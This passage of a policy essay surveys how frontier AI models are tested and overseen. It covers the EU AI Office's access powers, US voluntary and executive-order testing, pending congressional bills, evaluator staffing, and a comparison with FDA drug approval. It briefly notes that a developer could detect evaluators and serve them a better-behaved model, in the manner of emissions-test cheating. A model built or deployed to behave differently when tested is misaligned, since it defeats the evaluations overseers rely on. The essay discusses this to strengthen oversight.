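Some proposals impose consequences after an incident rather than a failed test. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. Companies that defy an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and models that a company does not offer to others. The break-in at Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, fits both exclusions, so the bill might not have covered it.

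### The European Commission's power to test a model

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission's AI Office test a model in two situations. The office can test a model to check whether the developer has complied with the law, but only after finding that the developer's documents aren't enough to show this. If the model has systemic risks, the office can also test it to investigate them, particularly after a warning from the Commission's panel of independent scientists.

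The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission gets access to a model for evaluation. The Commission issues a decision that specifies the technical means and a deadline. It can ask for an ordinary connection to the model, but also for the source code, the model's weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Its access can match that of the developer's own employees. The developer must make sure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum speeds. Speed matters because GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's network took more than 42 hours, and a developer could ruin such a test just by slowing the connection.

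The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the testers' activity, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. A developer that could read the test questions could train its next model on them. It could also recognise the testers' account and serve them a better-behaved version, much as Volkswagen's cars detected laboratory emissions tests. But without logs, the developer can't check the Commission's work from its own records, and after the accidents of 2026 it might also worry about a hacking test that it can't watch.

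Outside experts can run the evaluation for the Commission. Before it appoints one, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, or has had a contract with any developer in at least the past 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and keep what they learn confidential, and the developer may object to an appointment. The Commission can choose experts from a standing list or appoint members of its scientific panel directly.

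Most people who know how to test frontier models learned it by working for the companies that make them. Irregular, for example, has assessed models for OpenAI and built tests for Anthropic. The Regulation only requires the Commission to take such ties into account, so a recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify a tester. A strict reading of this rule would leave very few candidates, but a lenient one would allow the dependence on developers that it is meant to prevent.

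After a bad result, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses or that denies it access to the model. A developer facing a fine gets the preliminary findings, access to the file and at least 21 days to reply. In an emergency the Commission can take interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. For this it needs a prima facie case that the developer has broken the Act. That shouldn't often be an obstacle, because Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, and releasing a plainly dangerous model without adequate safeguards would probably breach it.

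The European Commission therefore has strong powers to test models and can block them, but it does not have to approve them before release, so a developer can release a model the Commission has never examined. Its powers also cover only the general-purpose model. If the symptom-checker gave bad advice because of its interface, the Commission could test the underlying model thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

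### Voluntary testing in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the main civilian AI tester in the American government. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

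President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, gives the lead to a different agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), which must run a classified benchmark of models' abilities in cyberattack and cyberdefence. A model that does well enough becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Thirty days is ample for a test like AISI's simulated network but too short for a trial like the eight-week laboratory study with beginners. Because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, a model that was unusually helpful with biological weapons but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

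Keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from training for it, but it also makes the result nearly impossible to dispute. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the secret process with the EU's published criteria. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, warns that developers may learn little about how the government evaluated their models, and that the order sets no deadlines for the government's replies. The government could fix much of this by publishing the abilities it measures and the thresholds it uses, while keeping the tasks secret.

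The order disclaims any licensing or approval requirement. Lawyers doubted from the start that it would stay voluntary in practice, and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) predicted that its review windows could become something companies feel obliged to follow. Before that could happen, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June, which took them out of public use. Six days later, four members of Congress from both parties asked for the legal basis, technical evaluations and criteria behind the decision, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

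On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues from this sequence that the programme is voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Center is a left-leaning think tank that often criticises the president, but the dates are enough to support its main point, because a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best product has good reason to agree to a request.

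The Center also raises the problem of political independence. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court over a defence contract while it was deciding whether Anthropic could sell its models. The Center concedes that the controls may have been justified, but without published criteria nobody outside can tell. In August, several senators made a related argument in the Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), telling the administration that a rigorous and predictable process for evaluating frontier models needs a statute.

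In September the administration moved back towards trusting the companies. Six of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed a one-page accord that commits them to internal controls, an internal team to monitor those controls, an outside auditor and board reviews. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* quotes the president calling the standards "morally binding". The accord set no dates, but in early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

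The developer will choose and pay these auditors, who will hold no licence that could be revoked. The accord is still an improvement for companies that had no outside checks. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer, on the risk of waiting. Purser said oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they do what they do.

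### The proposals before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) has the best comparison of the latest bills. Its table also includes an older Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and a draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers when Politico published it in October.

| Proposal | Who tests | Subject of the tests | Consequence | Status |
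|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | The Department of Energy | Loss of control, use as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure and similar dangers | Release is illegal for a developer that doesn't take part, with fines of at least $1 million a day | Introduced in September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, as Rep. Lori Trahan has revised it | Licensed private verifiers | Catastrophic risks, including those from AI that helps build new AI | A new Commerce Department regulator could block dangerous models | Original in committee since July 2026, revision announced in November |
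| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Risks of the most advanced models | No release without approval | Introduced on 3 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside companies | Whether a model meets federal safety standards, before internal or public use | The Commerce Secretary could block release, and developers would be liable for some harms | Discussion draft |
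| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators, who need no licence | Catastrophic risks | The government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Leaked in October 2026, with changes promised |

All five concern advanced models and severe dangers. None would require the symptom-checker's maker to test it on patients. If its underlying model qualified, the required tests would be about catastrophes. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to covering ordinary uses, though it would require only documents. The July version would have required developers to publish a report on each model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation before release for systems that help make decisions about people,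 such as hiring. Like New York City's hiring law, it targets discrimination, and it has received far less attention than the frontier bills.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to submit their models for testing, but not to pass. A developer whose model did terribly could still release it, because the ban applies only to those who don't take part. The Energy Department would use what it learned to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress. This design is reasonable while the government doesn't yet know where to set the pass mark, but it would be odd to keep it for long. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September.

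The FRONTIER Act lost some support when Trahan revised it. The original had six sponsors from both parties, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not signed on to the changes. One change would let states keep laws that are stricter than the federal one. The main complaint against the bill's predecessor, a June draft, had been its treatment of state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance because it would have overridden so many state laws.

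Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three new bills. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require set levels of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. They think its biggest weakness is timing, because the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in early 2027, routine testing would begin in the second half of 2028, several generations of models later.

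Anthropic's draft is the weakest of the five on testing. It would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that the company admitted was "not precise enough", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft would make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That seems right if the government can keep using export controls as it did in June, but less clear if a court would strike those controls down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed something much tougher. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the outline he published on 30 November includes independent tests, government authority to block unsafe models, and evaluators with "employee-like access"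 inside companies.

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House but not to override a veto, which takes 290 votes there and 67 in the Senate, and Trump has preferred what he calls self-policing. Outside audits may have the best chance of becoming law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Rep. Sam Liccardo named them as one of the ideas that already had support from both large developers and safety advocates.

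### Access and staff

Besides a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, an evaluator may need the model's weights and the company's internal documents. With the weights, it can retrain the model as someone who stole it might. It can use the documents to check that the model it tested is the one the company is about to sell.

Outside evaluators have often had little time. OpenAI's outside testers had at most three weeks with GPT-5.5. A year earlier, in April 2025, METR wrote that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time with simple tools, and that it expected more effort to draw better performance from the model. OpenAI invites more outside testers than most of its competitors do, so these cases are probably among the better examples of current practice.

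A right of access, such as the Commission now has, would remove the need to bargain. Placing evaluators inside companies, as the SAFE AI Act would, would also give them more time, because they could follow a model through its training instead of having to learn everything about it in three weeks. But they could come to see things the company's way, as critics have long worried happens to the examiners that bank regulators in several countries post permanently in large banks. Rotating the staff every couple of years would help, though some knowledge would be lost.

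The other limit is the number of people who can do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology says the compulsory pre-release test in one proposal it reviewed "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". In 2024 Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute that became CAISI, while Britain's AISI had a budget of about £66 million a year by 2025. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, who also handled policy, research funding and the rest of the Act. The American executive order came with no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how the government would pay for the new tasks or who would do the technical work on the benchmark.

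The reviews would need a fairly small staff. Suppose five developers each release a major model every two months, and each review occupies six specialists for 30 days. That makes 30 reviews a year, which 15 specialists could do. Keeping the tests hard enough takes more work. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, which already needs a successor. An agency also has to hire its 15 specialists while competing with AI companies that pay several times a civil servant's salary. The British institute has recruited well, partly by paying above normal government rates, so this obstacle can be overcome.

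Testing specific uses would take far more staff. If an agency spent only two weeks of one reviewer's time on each AI medical device on the FDA's list, it would need more than 60 people for a year, and medicine is only one field. An agency could realistically check a sample of trials that the makers had paid for, concentrating on the products with the most users.

### Approval before release, as for drugs

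People who want the strictest rules often point to drug regulation. Since 1938 American companies have had to submit evidence of safety to the FDA before selling a new drug, a rule Congress passed after a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people. Since 1962 they have also had to show, normally with controlled trials, that the drug works for each use on its label. The company pays for and runs the trials, government scientists examine the data, and the drug can't be sold until those scientists are satisfied.

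The 1962 law provides the best evidence for this approach. It led the FDA to review the drugs that had come on the market since 1938 with evidence of safety alone. By 1984 the agency had dealt with 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, nearly a third, ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing some of these for decades. Disclosure is supposed to let medical journals and rival companies expose such drugs, but they mostly hadn't, despite having the opportunity. Companies rarely ran good trials until they had to, and a buyer couldn't tell from the label whether a drug worked. Both points apply closely to the symptom-checker, which has a named use, a definable group of users and errors that a trial can count.

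Approval would also be fairer than the current US system. Officials already decide when some models may come out, without published criteria or a way to appeal. Under a statute, they would have to state the standard, meet a deadline and defend a refusal in court. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as formalising the administration's current approach. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn the decision. This proposal stops short of full approval but rests on the same objection to officials deciding without set rules.

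The comparison with drug approval fits frontier models less well. A pill contains the same molecule from year to year, and the FDA can ask whether it lowers blood pressure more than a placebo does. A model's developer may update it every few weeks, and there is no agreed measure of "safe enough" against network attacks. Officials would have to invent one, and the public would then treat approval as a guarantee. Prescription drugs also reach patients through doctors. American doctors may prescribe a drug for uses that the FDA never approved, and they are responsible for that decision. No doctor is involved when someone asks a general chatbot about chest pain.

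The classic objection to review before release is that it causes delay. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug in about ten months, after years of trials. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market, and that patients had lost more than they gained. Later researchers disputed how much of the fall the law had caused, but officials do have the incentive to delay that worried Peltzman. If they approve a harmful product, they end up before a congressional committee, whereas few people ever learn that a useful product came out a year late. Delaying AI models also hurts defenders, who use the newest models to find flaws in their own software, while criminals could download an unreviewed foreign model.

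Officials who approve models could also use that power to favour particular companies. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds back one company's model while clearing a model from a competitor his family has invested in. Published criteria and appeals would make this harder, though a government can still do a lot of damage by being slow. Some proposals would extend the power well beyond safety. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework that would require federal approval before high-risk systems are released and a charter from Congress before any AI company valued at $1 billion or more could do business.

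Drug law has a lighter procedure that has had less attention in this debate. Before a company gives an experimental drug to people, it sends the FDA its plans and data. It may start the trial after 30 days unless the agency orders a hold, and the agency must explain any hold. A law on frontier AI could copy this almost exactly by letting developers release a model after a fixed period unless the government found a specified danger. The American executive order already uses a 30-day window, but it gives the government no legal power to order a hold and no duty to give reasons.

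The choice between the two procedures depends largely on how well Congress would fund CAISI. If the agency had too few testers, a rule that required approval would delay every model, including harmless ones, and developers would press Congress to weaken the rule. A rule that allowed release after 30 days would let through models that nobody had properly examined. A legislature that feared a catastrophe more than a slower industry would prefer to require approval. Under either rule, more testers would benefit both developers with safe models and a public worried about unsafe ones.
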